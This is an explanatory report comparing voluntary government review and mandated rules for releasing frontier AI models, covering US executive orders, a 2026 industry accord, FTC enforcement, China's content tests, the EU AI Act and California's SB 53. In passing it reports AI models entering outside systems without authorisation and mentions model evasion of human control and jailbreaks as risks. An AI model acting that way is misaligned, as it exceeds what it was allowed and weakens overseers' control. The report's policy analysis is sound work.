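# Cooperative review or mandated requirements before the release of advanced AI models: designs and evidence

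## How pre-release regulation of AI models can differ

Pre-release regulation of artificial intelligence covers arrangements in which someone outside a company examines a new AI model, or sets conditions on it, before the company offers it to users. In cooperative review, a developer (the company that trains a model and decides on its release) lets a government test the model without being legally required to. A mandated requirement is a legal duty with a penalty for failing to meet it. The strictest mandated design is an approval regime, also known as licensing or preclearance, under which release is unlawful until an authority consents. Legal force and rigidity are separate matters, and a government can combine them in several ways, although public debate tends to present the choice as one between flexible cooperation and rigid law.

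### Models, releases and evaluations

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier models, the models at issue here, as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced systems of their time. This definition is awkward to use in law because it changes as the technology advances. Developers need to know whether a duty applies before they have to meet it, yet some capabilities emerge unpredictably during training. Lawmakers have therefore used the amount of computation in training as a first filter. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for the general-purpose models it regulates most strictly at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), while President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶. *From Principles to Rules* describes compute as only a proxy for capability, which is itself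 only a proxy for risk. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), instead classes a model as a "covered frontier model" when its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

"Release" can also mean several things. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API (which lets outside programs send requests to a model on someone else's servers), downloadable and fully open. For a regulator, the important steps are internal use, access for selected partners, public access and the release of the model's weights.

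A law that takes effect when a model enters the market does not cover the developer's internal use of it before then. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, predicts that the companies building the most advanced future systems will deploy them in-house before anyone else sees them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that in-house versions often have fewer safeguards and wider powers than the product on sale. Some comply with any request, and some can write code or start training runs.

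Partners usually get access next. While the group of users is small and the model is still on the developer's servers, the developer can update or withdraw it with little disruption. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives this as a reason for widening access gradually. When the public gets access through an app or API, the developer can still update or withdraw the model, but far more people are able to use it.

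Once anyone can download a model's weights, the numerical parameters it learns in training, the developer cannot recall them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that users can remove the safeguards by further training and that the developer cannot see what they do afterwards. It concludes that the thresholds for taking precautions before release should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. The framework comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models itself, so the conclusion does not stem from hostility to openness.

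A pre-release evaluation can include two kinds of test. Capability tests measure the worst that the model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping a novice toward a biological weapon. Safeguard tests measure how easily a user can get at those abilities in the finished product. Much safeguard testing is red-teaming, which President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines as structured testing in which people adopt an attacker's methods to find flaws. Under that order, a model with dangerous abilities could count as a "dual-use foundation model" even if it had technical safeguards meant to keep users from those abilities. Reviewers may also read documents such as the developer's own risk assessment or a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. After the review, the developer can add safeguards, narrow access,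 delay the release, or go ahead unchanged.

An evaluation gives a lower limit on what a model can do, because it shows only what the testers got out of it with the tools and time they had. A clean result therefore doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports an argument by Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations that a model that seems unremarkable in isolated testing could become a potent cyber tool once someone connects it to an automated system with access to real infrastructure.

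### From the 2023 commitments to the order of June 2026

In July 2023, after hearings in Congress, several leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Biden's executive order followed on 30 October 2023. According to Schuett and colleagues, it imposed reporting requirements on systems more advanced than any then in existence. Accounts differ on how far the order bound companies. PPC Land describes a duty to run safety tests and share the results before public deployment, while Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that the order never directly imposed binding requirements on AI firms. The accounts differ partly because an executive order instructs federal agencies, and any duty on a company has to come through them. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and his administration called its requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". In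 May 2026 the administration announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government assess models before public release. On 2 June, amid government alarm over the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find unknown software flaws, Trump signed an order for a voluntary review framework that disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing.

PPC Land calls the new framework a voluntary version of almost exactly what Trump had abolished. Both rest on the idea that the government should see powerful models before the public does, but the new framework covers fewer risks. The 2026 threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, whereas the 2023 definition also included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the evasion of human control. Any comparison of the two periods therefore has to separate the change in scope from the change in legal force.

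### Six design choices

The phrase "flexible versus rigid" combines at least six separate choices: legal force, the form of the standard, timing, who decides on release, the sanction, and what becomes public. The table includes AI rules now in force, proposals, and rules from other industries.

| Choice | Option | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | US developers may offer the government early access to a covered model | Federal Register |
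| | Mandatory | Developers of the EU's most demanding class of model must report serious incidents | Schuett and colleagues |
| Form of the standard | Prescriptive rule | Test for dangerous capabilities by one fixed protocol | Schuett and colleagues |
| | Performance standard | Keep risk below a set threshold, by any method | Schuett and colleagues |
| | Management-based duty | Write and follow one's own risk plan, as food processors do | Coglianese and Crum |
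| | General duty | Pay damages if the model causes harm | Schuett and colleagues |
| Timing | Before or during training | Share information on planned training, as the 2023 order envisaged | Coglianese and Crum |
| | Before release | Give the government access before trusted partners receive the model | Federal Register |
| | After release | Report an incident within 72 hours, under New York's law | Kwon and Casper |
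| Who decides on release | Developer | The June 2026 order leaves the decision with the company | Federal Register |
| | Authority | Nuclear plant operators need a licence from the US regulator | Schuett and colleagues |
| Sanction | None | A developer stays out of the 2026 framework and pays no penalty | PPC Land |
| | After a breach | A fine, or removal of the system from the market | Schuett and colleagues |
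| | Before release | No release without a licence or insurance | Schuett and colleagues |
| What becomes public | Nothing | The classified US benchmark of cyber capabilities | Federal Register |
| | Summary for officials only | California's confidential risk summaries | Kwon and Casper |
| | Published account | A system card, which describes a system and how it works | Schuett and colleagues |

The form of the standard causes the most confusion. The US National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) classifies rules by whether they require a means or an end, and whether they address one contributor to a risk or the risk as a whole. For a single contributor, a prescriptive rule requires a particular means, and a performance standard requires a particular end. For the whole risk, a management-based rule requires a management system, and a general duty requires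 firms to avoid the catastrophe. People often mislabel management-based rules as performance-based because both give firms some flexibility. The mistake matters for AI because a developer could fully comply with a management-based rule, which requires a process but no particular result, and still release a dangerous model.

Coglianese and Crum nonetheless think this form suits AI best. They argue that a regulator must know the right action in advance to write a prescriptive rule, and that AI tools are too varied and change too fast for that. They would instead require each firm to look for its own risks and keep people watching its tools. Much of their case draws on the breadth of AI, from self-driving cars to hiring software. It is somewhat weaker for pre-release review, which covers a small class of models and where a few hazards are specific enough to test for. They accept prescriptive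 rules for well-specified risks, but expect general-purpose models to be hard to test because they have so many uses.

Schuett and colleagues would likewise begin with broad principles, under close oversight, and turn more of them into rules as knowledge grows. They say this approach assumes that developers are best placed to innovate on safety but have incentives that diverge from the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed instructions. Anyone who rejects these assumptions has reason to want more rules, and sooner. Under either approach, the regulator needs staff who can tell whether a company takes its risk plan seriously or has it only on paper. The National Academies expect management-based rules to fall short where a regulator lacks that capacity.

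Timing is harder to settle than it looks in the table. Kwon and Casper observe that a company can retrain and reconnect an internal system continuously, without the version numbers and launch dates that an outside product needs. A single check before release therefore covers the system only as it is at that moment. In practice, "who decides" also involves two rulings, first on whether a model falls under the regime and then on its release. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the first ruling. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), stresses that this gives an intelligence agency a role one might expect a civilian body to have.

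California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, is a flexible mandate. Developers it covers must summarise risks from internal use every quarter and review their safety framework (the document setting out which risks they test for and how they respond) once a year. Kwon and Casper count it as a gap that the law does not define which system changes require a new disclosure between reports. This flexibility spares developers needless paperwork, but it also allows them to keep a significant change from the regulator for months.

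The June 2026 framework reverses this combination. Developers can choose whether to take part, but those that do will face a benchmark that the government designs and keeps classified, and the order gives them no right to challenge a ruling on coverage in court. Staying out may also become difficult. Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), advises clients that participation may become an industry norm, and Ropes & Gray uses the phrase "mandatory implications" in its headline. These are lawyers' forecasts about a new order, so they show that a voluntary scheme could bind developers in practice, but not whether this one does.

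### Outcomes to compare

The safety outcome most closely tied to reviewers' work is the number of flaws that they find and developers then fix before release. Finding a flaw protects people only if it is fixed, and a rising count may reflect more thorough searching as much as worse models. Preventing a dangerous release matters more but is much harder to establish, because it requires knowing that the developer would have gone ahead without the review and that serious harm would probably have followed. Incidents are the harms and near-harms that still happen, either after release or during internal use. They are what the public ultimately cares about, but the count depends on who has to report what, so a country with a strict reporting law can look more dangerous than one with none.

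For innovation, delay is the time between when a developer would have released a model without regulation and when it did. This is hard to measure because planned release dates are often private and companies miss their own deadlines for many reasons. Compliance costs include staff time, computing and legal advice. A fixed cost that is minor for a large developer may keep a small one from entering the market, and firms that never enter don't appear in the data.

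Users lose benefits when a requirement delays or prevents a model's release. For example, defenders miss software flaws that they would have found with the model. Some benefits depend on the kind of release. Tse and colleagues list uses that open weights make easier, such as adapting models to languages that large companies neglect and working on sensitive data that must stay on the premises. Users would lose these benefits if a requirement in effect ended open release, even if every closed model came out on time.

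Some events both slow innovation and improve safety, such as a ten-day delay that a developer spends repairing a safeguard. A study that counts only one of these effects will favour the design its author already preferred.

### Why causal evidence is scarce

Measuring the effect of a review regime would require comparing similar models with and without it, but few companies build frontier models and few jurisdictions have a regime to study. Models are also not assigned to review at random. Craig McDonogh, a consultant whose analysis PPC Land reports, expects companies that already test extensively to volunteer and companies that do less to decline. If the reviewed models then proved safer, the whole difference might come from the developers. Comparing the years before and after a new regime also fails to isolate its effect. Alarm over Mythos hastened the June 2026 order, so review expanded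 just as the risk was rising. Secrecy hides much of the remaining evidence, since outsiders cannot see a classified benchmark and regulators have no independent way to find out which systems a company runs internally.

Because catastrophes are rare, a period without one is weak evidence that review works. If, for illustration, the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 2 per cent without review and 1 per cent with it, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 without review and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 with it. Ten such years would raise the odds that review works by a factor of only about 1.1, even though review halves the yearly risk in this example. The National Academies faced the same problem with pipelines and offshore drilling. They suggest that regulators and firms track near misses, but caution that these may not follow the risk of major accidents closely enough to support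 enforceable targets. Frequent harms are easier to study. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less toxic air pollution in American states with laws requiring prevention plans, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food processors became subject to a similar requirement.

Researchers must therefore rely on less direct evidence about frontier models. Legal texts establish what a developer must do and what it risks by refusing, while compliance studies examine whether developers comply. Formal models use mathematics to work out how developers and regulators with given aims would behave. They can show that an effect is possible and which assumptions would reverse it. Reports on single releases can trace how a review changed a decision, but the cases made public are seldom typical. Testing records list the flaws that government reviewers found, but not which of them the developer's own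 staff would have caught soon afterwards. Release dates and the number of new firms provide some evidence about delay and market entry, but many other causes affect both. The best causal estimates come from other regulated industries, and applying them to AI requires arguing that it resembles medicines or chemical plants in the relevant respects. Surveys record what experts, companies and voters expect or want, which is better evidence of a regime's political prospects than of its effect on safety.

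## What cooperative review asks of developers

The main American text on cooperative review is section 3 of the White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The section gives instructions only to federal agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to set up a test of models' cyber capabilities and design a framework that developers could join voluntarily. There are also testing agreements between developers and government institutes, and a set of public promises that six companies signed at the White House in September.

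### The procedure in the June 2026 order

The procedure can begin during a model's development, when the developer may ask the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model. The agencies answer through a classified benchmarking process. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The sentence that gives the director this role directly follows the one about setting the threshold, so the role plausibly covers both setting the threshold and ruling on each model. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no assurance of learning how its model scored or how far it was from the threshold.

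If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The order requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insiders who might leak or steal the model. It doesn't define "access". Agencies might receive the weights, or they might only send requests to a model on the developer's servers, and the safeguards might be on or off. These details largely determine how much testers can find. After a bad result, the order doesn't require the agencies to report their findings to the developer or the developer to repair anything, and it gives nobody the power to hold the model back.

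The developer and the government then choose together which "trusted partners" will get the model early, so a company that takes part gives up some control over who its first users are. The order says this early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2, which has the same aim, directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find software flaws and coordinate the patches.

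Together, the two sections describe a head start for defenders at least as much as an inspection of the model. The administration's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, supports this reading because it presents the framework as a way to give trusted partners secure early access. A head start could reduce harm even if reviewers found no fault in the model's safeguards, because defenders would have time to patch their systems before attackers had the same tool. It would do much less about dangers that patching cannot fix, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

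### What the 30 days measure

The window in the executive order is the 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner, and the public comes later still. Many accounts instead describe the window as 30 days before public release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says "before deployment" in its introduction, although its detailed summary has the correct wording.

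If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and uses the full 30-day window, partners could receive it on 31 March. If the developer then kept it among partners for another 30 days, the public would get it on 30 April, 60 days after the government did. The order sets no minimum or maximum for the partner stage, so the total could be shorter or much longer. The developer could also offer the government less than the 30-day maximum.

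None of this shows how much delay the framework causes. Some developers would have started with a small group of users anyway, and government testing can run alongside a company's own final checks, so their added delay might be close to zero. The delay could approach 30 days for a company with a finished model ready to send to partners at once. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise developers to allow for the window in their release schedules and warn customers that new models may reach them later.

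### What section 3(c) rules out

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 as its authority for a licensing scheme, but Congress can still pass a licensing law, and an agency may still use any powers it has under other statutes. Some officials had earlier likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) says the text "explicitly forbids this approach", which is a broader claim than the wording supports.

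Within days of the order, according to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, a dispute over the cyber implications of Anthropic's latest models led to government export controls. A developer can face a compulsory restriction from one part of the government while its dealings with another part remain voluntary. Section 3(c) rules out only one reading of one section, so developers would be unwise to treat it as a promise that the government will never require approval.

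### From the May draft to an unpublished framework

The administration had planned to sign a nearly identical order in late May, with technology executives present. Lennett reports that the administration called off the ceremony after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China. The draft already described the framework as voluntary and contained the disclaimer on licensing. It allowed the government access for up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners, which the June text reduced to 30.

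The sequence suggests that industry pressure shortened the window, though Lennett does not report who proposed the new figure. The executives also seem to have expected a voluntary window to bind them to some degree, since a company could ignore a 90-day window as easily as a 30-day one. Musk's company, xAI, had agreed in May to let the government assess its models, so it is very unlikely that he opposed the draft because he rejected all testing.

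The change did not satisfy critics on either side. Senator Bernie Sanders called the June order voluntary and said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction" and feared that officials would use such open-ended orders to control other aspects of AI, including content. Both objections can be right, because a scheme with no published rules can be too weak to stop a dangerous release and still give officials informal influence over companies that depend on their goodwill.

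A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House briefed companies privately on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day. Semafor pointed out that if the text stayed private, firms outside the briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Semafor also expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, which would mean a fairly small change for companies already working with government testers.

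Three people familiar with the framework told POLITICO that it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The order contains no such exemption, and its threshold depends on cyber capabilities alone. The article adds that open models did not yet match the most advanced American products, so the exemption may matter little at first, but it would matter a great deal once an open model passed the threshold. Tse and colleagues argued for stricter thresholds before open releases, whereas the reported exemption does the reverse. The sources were anonymous, however, and without the framework's text nobody outside the briefing can check whether the exemption is total.

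In September the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to publish it. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results of a review, or even whether a company took part, so outsiders depend on what companies choose to say. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but a company whose review went badly has little reason to mention it.

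### The costs of joining and of staying out

Developers need to prepare before they send a model to the NSA. Levi and colleagues advise them to assess their models' cyber capabilities in advance and to obtain security clearances for the staff who will handle a classified evaluation. Developers also need procedures to protect trade secrets during the review. Morrison Foerster adds that developers may need to change existing agreements with partners, which may not allow for government access. These are lawyers' recommendations, not measurements of the work involved, but they indicate what developers would have to do. Much of this work, such as getting clearances, takes longer than 30 days, so it has to begin well before a model is ready.

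A developer that stays out faces no penalty under the order, but Levi and colleagues say it could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources and being chosen as a trusted partner. A developer that sells to the armed forces has much to lose from a poor relationship with the NSA, while one that sells mainly to consumers abroad may be unaffected. Companies with few ties to the government are therefore under the least pressure to take part, and nothing suggests that their models would be the safest.

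### Testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI

Government testing by agreement predates the June order. In the United States, this testing is done by CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. The order doesn't name the centre. It gives the Commerce Department a consultative role in designing the framework and leaves the classified benchmark and the designation to the security agencies. The United States thus has two channels, the centre's testing agreements and the order's framework. The May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were made before the framework existed.

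The corresponding body in Britain is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Levi and colleagues say it works with leading developers to test frontier models for safety and security risks before deployment. They consider it a more institutionalised form of government review than the American framework, although it too is voluntary for now. Its scope also extends beyond cyber capabilities. Altman has said that working closely with the institutes in both countries will become more important as models grow more capable.

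A developer can legally refuse to sign such an agreement. Once it has signed, what it may hold back depends on the terms, especially which version of the model testers receive and when their access begins. Testers who receive only the finished product can test its safeguards but may miss abilities that the safeguards block. If testers get the model shortly before launch, they can still report a flaw, but the developer must then choose between fixing it after launch and delaying the launch. A voluntary agreement does not give the institute the power to make that choice.

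### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The accord followed a series of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four cases in which Anthropic's models entered outside systems without authorisation, as well as testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. Unlike the June order, the accord does not offer the government access to models. Instead, each company engages its own outside auditor.

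The companies promised four layers of control (detailed in the National Law Review). On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates for several of the steps, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Layer | What the company promises | Date agreed on 3 December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards are |
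| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | How independent it is of the staff who build the models |
| External auditor | Assess whether the controls and monitoring work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 | Qualifications, independence, methods and publication |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What it must do about a serious finding |

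In the National Academies' terms, this is a management-based design, but no law requires it and no regulator judges whether a company's controls are good enough. The National Law Review notes that the accord names no agency to supervise it and sets no penalty. In its view, the main weakness is that the accord has no rules on who qualifies as an independent auditor, how auditors test or what they report, and gives the government no role in choosing them. An auditor paid by the company can still do serious work, but much depends on safeguards for independence that nobody has written yet.

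The December dates make the accord easier to check, because an outsider can find out in January whether a company has announced an auditor. But CNA reports no date for a finished audit, and the companies may hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. The accord also does not require an audit before a release, so a company could keep every promise in the table and launch a model while its auditor was still at work.

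WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking several of the accord's steps in some form or had previously promised to. For those steps, the accord may add little except publicity. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned the trust placed in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan saw the approach as a balance between regulation and the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. The accord's text could support both views, because it lets companies try out better controls but provides no remedy if they do not.

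The accord also says it may make sense over time to "codify these steps into laws". The National Law Review says this may be the accord's most important sentence. Congress could make the four layers legal duties and set minimum rules for auditors while leaving the technical methods to companies. The voluntary period would then have served as a trial, but it would be informative only if someone outside the companies saw the audit results, which the accord does not ensure.

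Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the administration has since added some political pressure. Its Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter on 15 October and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on 12 February 2027, shortly after the accord's last date. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), one working group deals with the accord, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches and jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but named no sanction. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

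### How the Federal Trade Commission could enforce a promise

Andrew Ferguson, one of the force's four leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a voluntary promise may have legal effect. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023), a law firm's analysis of the July 2023 commitments, explains that although no law obliges a company to make a promise about safety, the FTC can treat a public promise as false or misleading if the company fails to keep it.

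In data privacy, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two former programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. Companies could choose whether to join, but falsely claiming to comply was unlawful. The FTC also judges a statement by the overall impression it makes on a reasonable consumer, so vague wording is not a complete defence. The law firm Kelley Drye concedes that most of the agency's privacy cases end in settlements, so courts have seldom tested the legal theory behind them.

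The obstacles are considerable. ICLE, a research centre that is generally wary of heavy regulation, sets out the elements of deception in its comments on a different FTC proposal, about the accuracy of AI systems. The agency must identify a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, judge it from the viewpoint of a reasonable consumer, and show that it is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose. Materiality could be difficult to show in the accord's case. A hospital might well choose a different supplier if it learned that a promised auditor did not exist, but someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters might not care.

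The promises also differ in how easily anyone could prove a breach. Hiring an auditor by 31 December is a definite act, but whether controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion. A company that only "aims" to convene a committee has promised little. ICLE also stresses that the Constitution protects commercial claims less than other speech. A company might argue that a document it signed with the president is a political statement, so the FTC's case would be stronger if the company had repeated the promise in its marketing. Kelley Drye made a similar point about the 2023 commitments, which several companies published on their own websites.

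Even if the FTC won a case, it would have acted only after the company broke its promise, and perhaps after the model's release. It could hold the company only to what it had said, so a careful company can respond by promising less. The FTC would have even less basis for a case under the June framework, because a developer that never says whether it took part has made no claim that could mislead anyone.

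The FTC is investigating AI companies, but it has not said that the investigation concerns the accord. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) cites press reports that the inquiry had been under way for months by 1 October, so it began before the companies signed. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October the agency subpoenaed both companies for documents on security incidents and safeguards and for some of their marketing materials. The request for marketing materials is consistent with a deception case, but it doesn't establish that the agency will bring one.

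State governments can also act against deceptive practices, under powers that Kelley Drye describes as virtually identical to federal ones. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer-protection law, Engadget reports. A company that has reached an understanding with the federal task force may still have to defend its public statements in a state court.

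## What mandated requirements ask of developers

A mandated requirement applies even to a company that has promised nothing, whereas consumer-protection law can hold a company only to what it chose to promise. The mandates now in force differ most in who decides what is safe enough. China's national standard sets percentage thresholds. The EU's AI Act lets the developer decide first and the European Commission dispute that decision, while the American states rely almost entirely on the developer's own written plan. Members of Congress have proposed stricter designs than the states', some with a power to stop a release, but Congress has passed none of them.

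### China's filing requirement

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rule normally covers chatbots for the general public. Mondaq calls the assessment a pivotal step in bringing a product to market. In practice the regulator examines the file before the service opens to the public, so filing works much like a licence, although the measures do not call it one. The measures cover only services for the public in mainland China, so a company can use a model internally without filing, however capable the model.

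The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, lists 31 risks in training data and output. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. The others are commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard also describes three tests of the model's output.

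| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by automated tools | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions on 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

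With the smallest samples, a model can pass the first test with 100 risky answers out of 1,000. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions in the second test and no more than 15 of the 300 in the third. The third test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive. Its questions must cover subjects including gender, health, and China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

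A provider may not train on a data source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy" content. An appendix calls for a library of at least 10,000 filter keywords, updated weekly, and for monthly updates to the question banks. Providers must also have a procedure for reassessing safety in-house after an important update to the model.

The standard is less rigid than these figures suggest. The 90 per cent pass mark is in its main text, but the sizes of the question banks and the two refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The appendix sets the size and coverage of the banks but not the questions, so two compliant banks could differ greatly in difficulty. The GB/T prefix in the standard's official number also marks it as recommended, not compulsory, and it gets most of its force from the filing process it was written to support. Its English translators,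 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt how far the authorities can enforce its stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping to build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping human control. The Chinese tests measure the content a service gives the public, whereas the American and European rules for frontier models mostly concern what a model can do. This makes prescriptive rules easier for China to write. Coglianese and Crum argued that a regulator must know the right action in advance to prescribe it, and the Chinese authorities know quite precisely which content they want to keep out. They also had help from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, which were among the organisations that drafted the standard.

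The authorities can warn a provider that breaks the measures, order it to correct the problem, or suspend its service. The provider may also face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

### The EU's duties without an approval step

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the Commission can designate other models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. Since companies plan large training runs well ahead, they can give notice before training ends. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

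Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act exempts many open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. A company that releases the weights of such a model therefore has the same duties as one that keeps them private, whereas the White House framework reportedly excludes open-weight models.

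The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that declines must show another way that it complies with the Act. A signatory writes a safety framework for all its models and a report on each one. The model report describes the evaluations and safeguards and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

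The signatory gives the report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model enters the EU market. In some cases it can send an interim version and complete the report within 15 business days. It doesn't have to wait for a reply, and the Act does not make a release unlawful merely because the AI Office has not yet read the report.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

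The Commission can keep a model off the market, but only if it acts, whereas in China the provider has to wait for the regulator's approval. This difference matters most when a regulator has too few qualified staff. An approval regime then delays models, including safe ones, while under the European design models come out on time but more of them go unexamined.

### California, New York and Illinois

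California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, before or at the release of a new model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The same office receives the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use.

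*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind California's law, which is that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The law sets no test or pass mark. It is also meant to produce evidence for later policy, out of concern that legislators who act now may entrench rules that don't work. The government's checking is less developed than the companies' side of the arrangement. Singer and colleagues think California still has to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and settle how detailed a company's framework must be.

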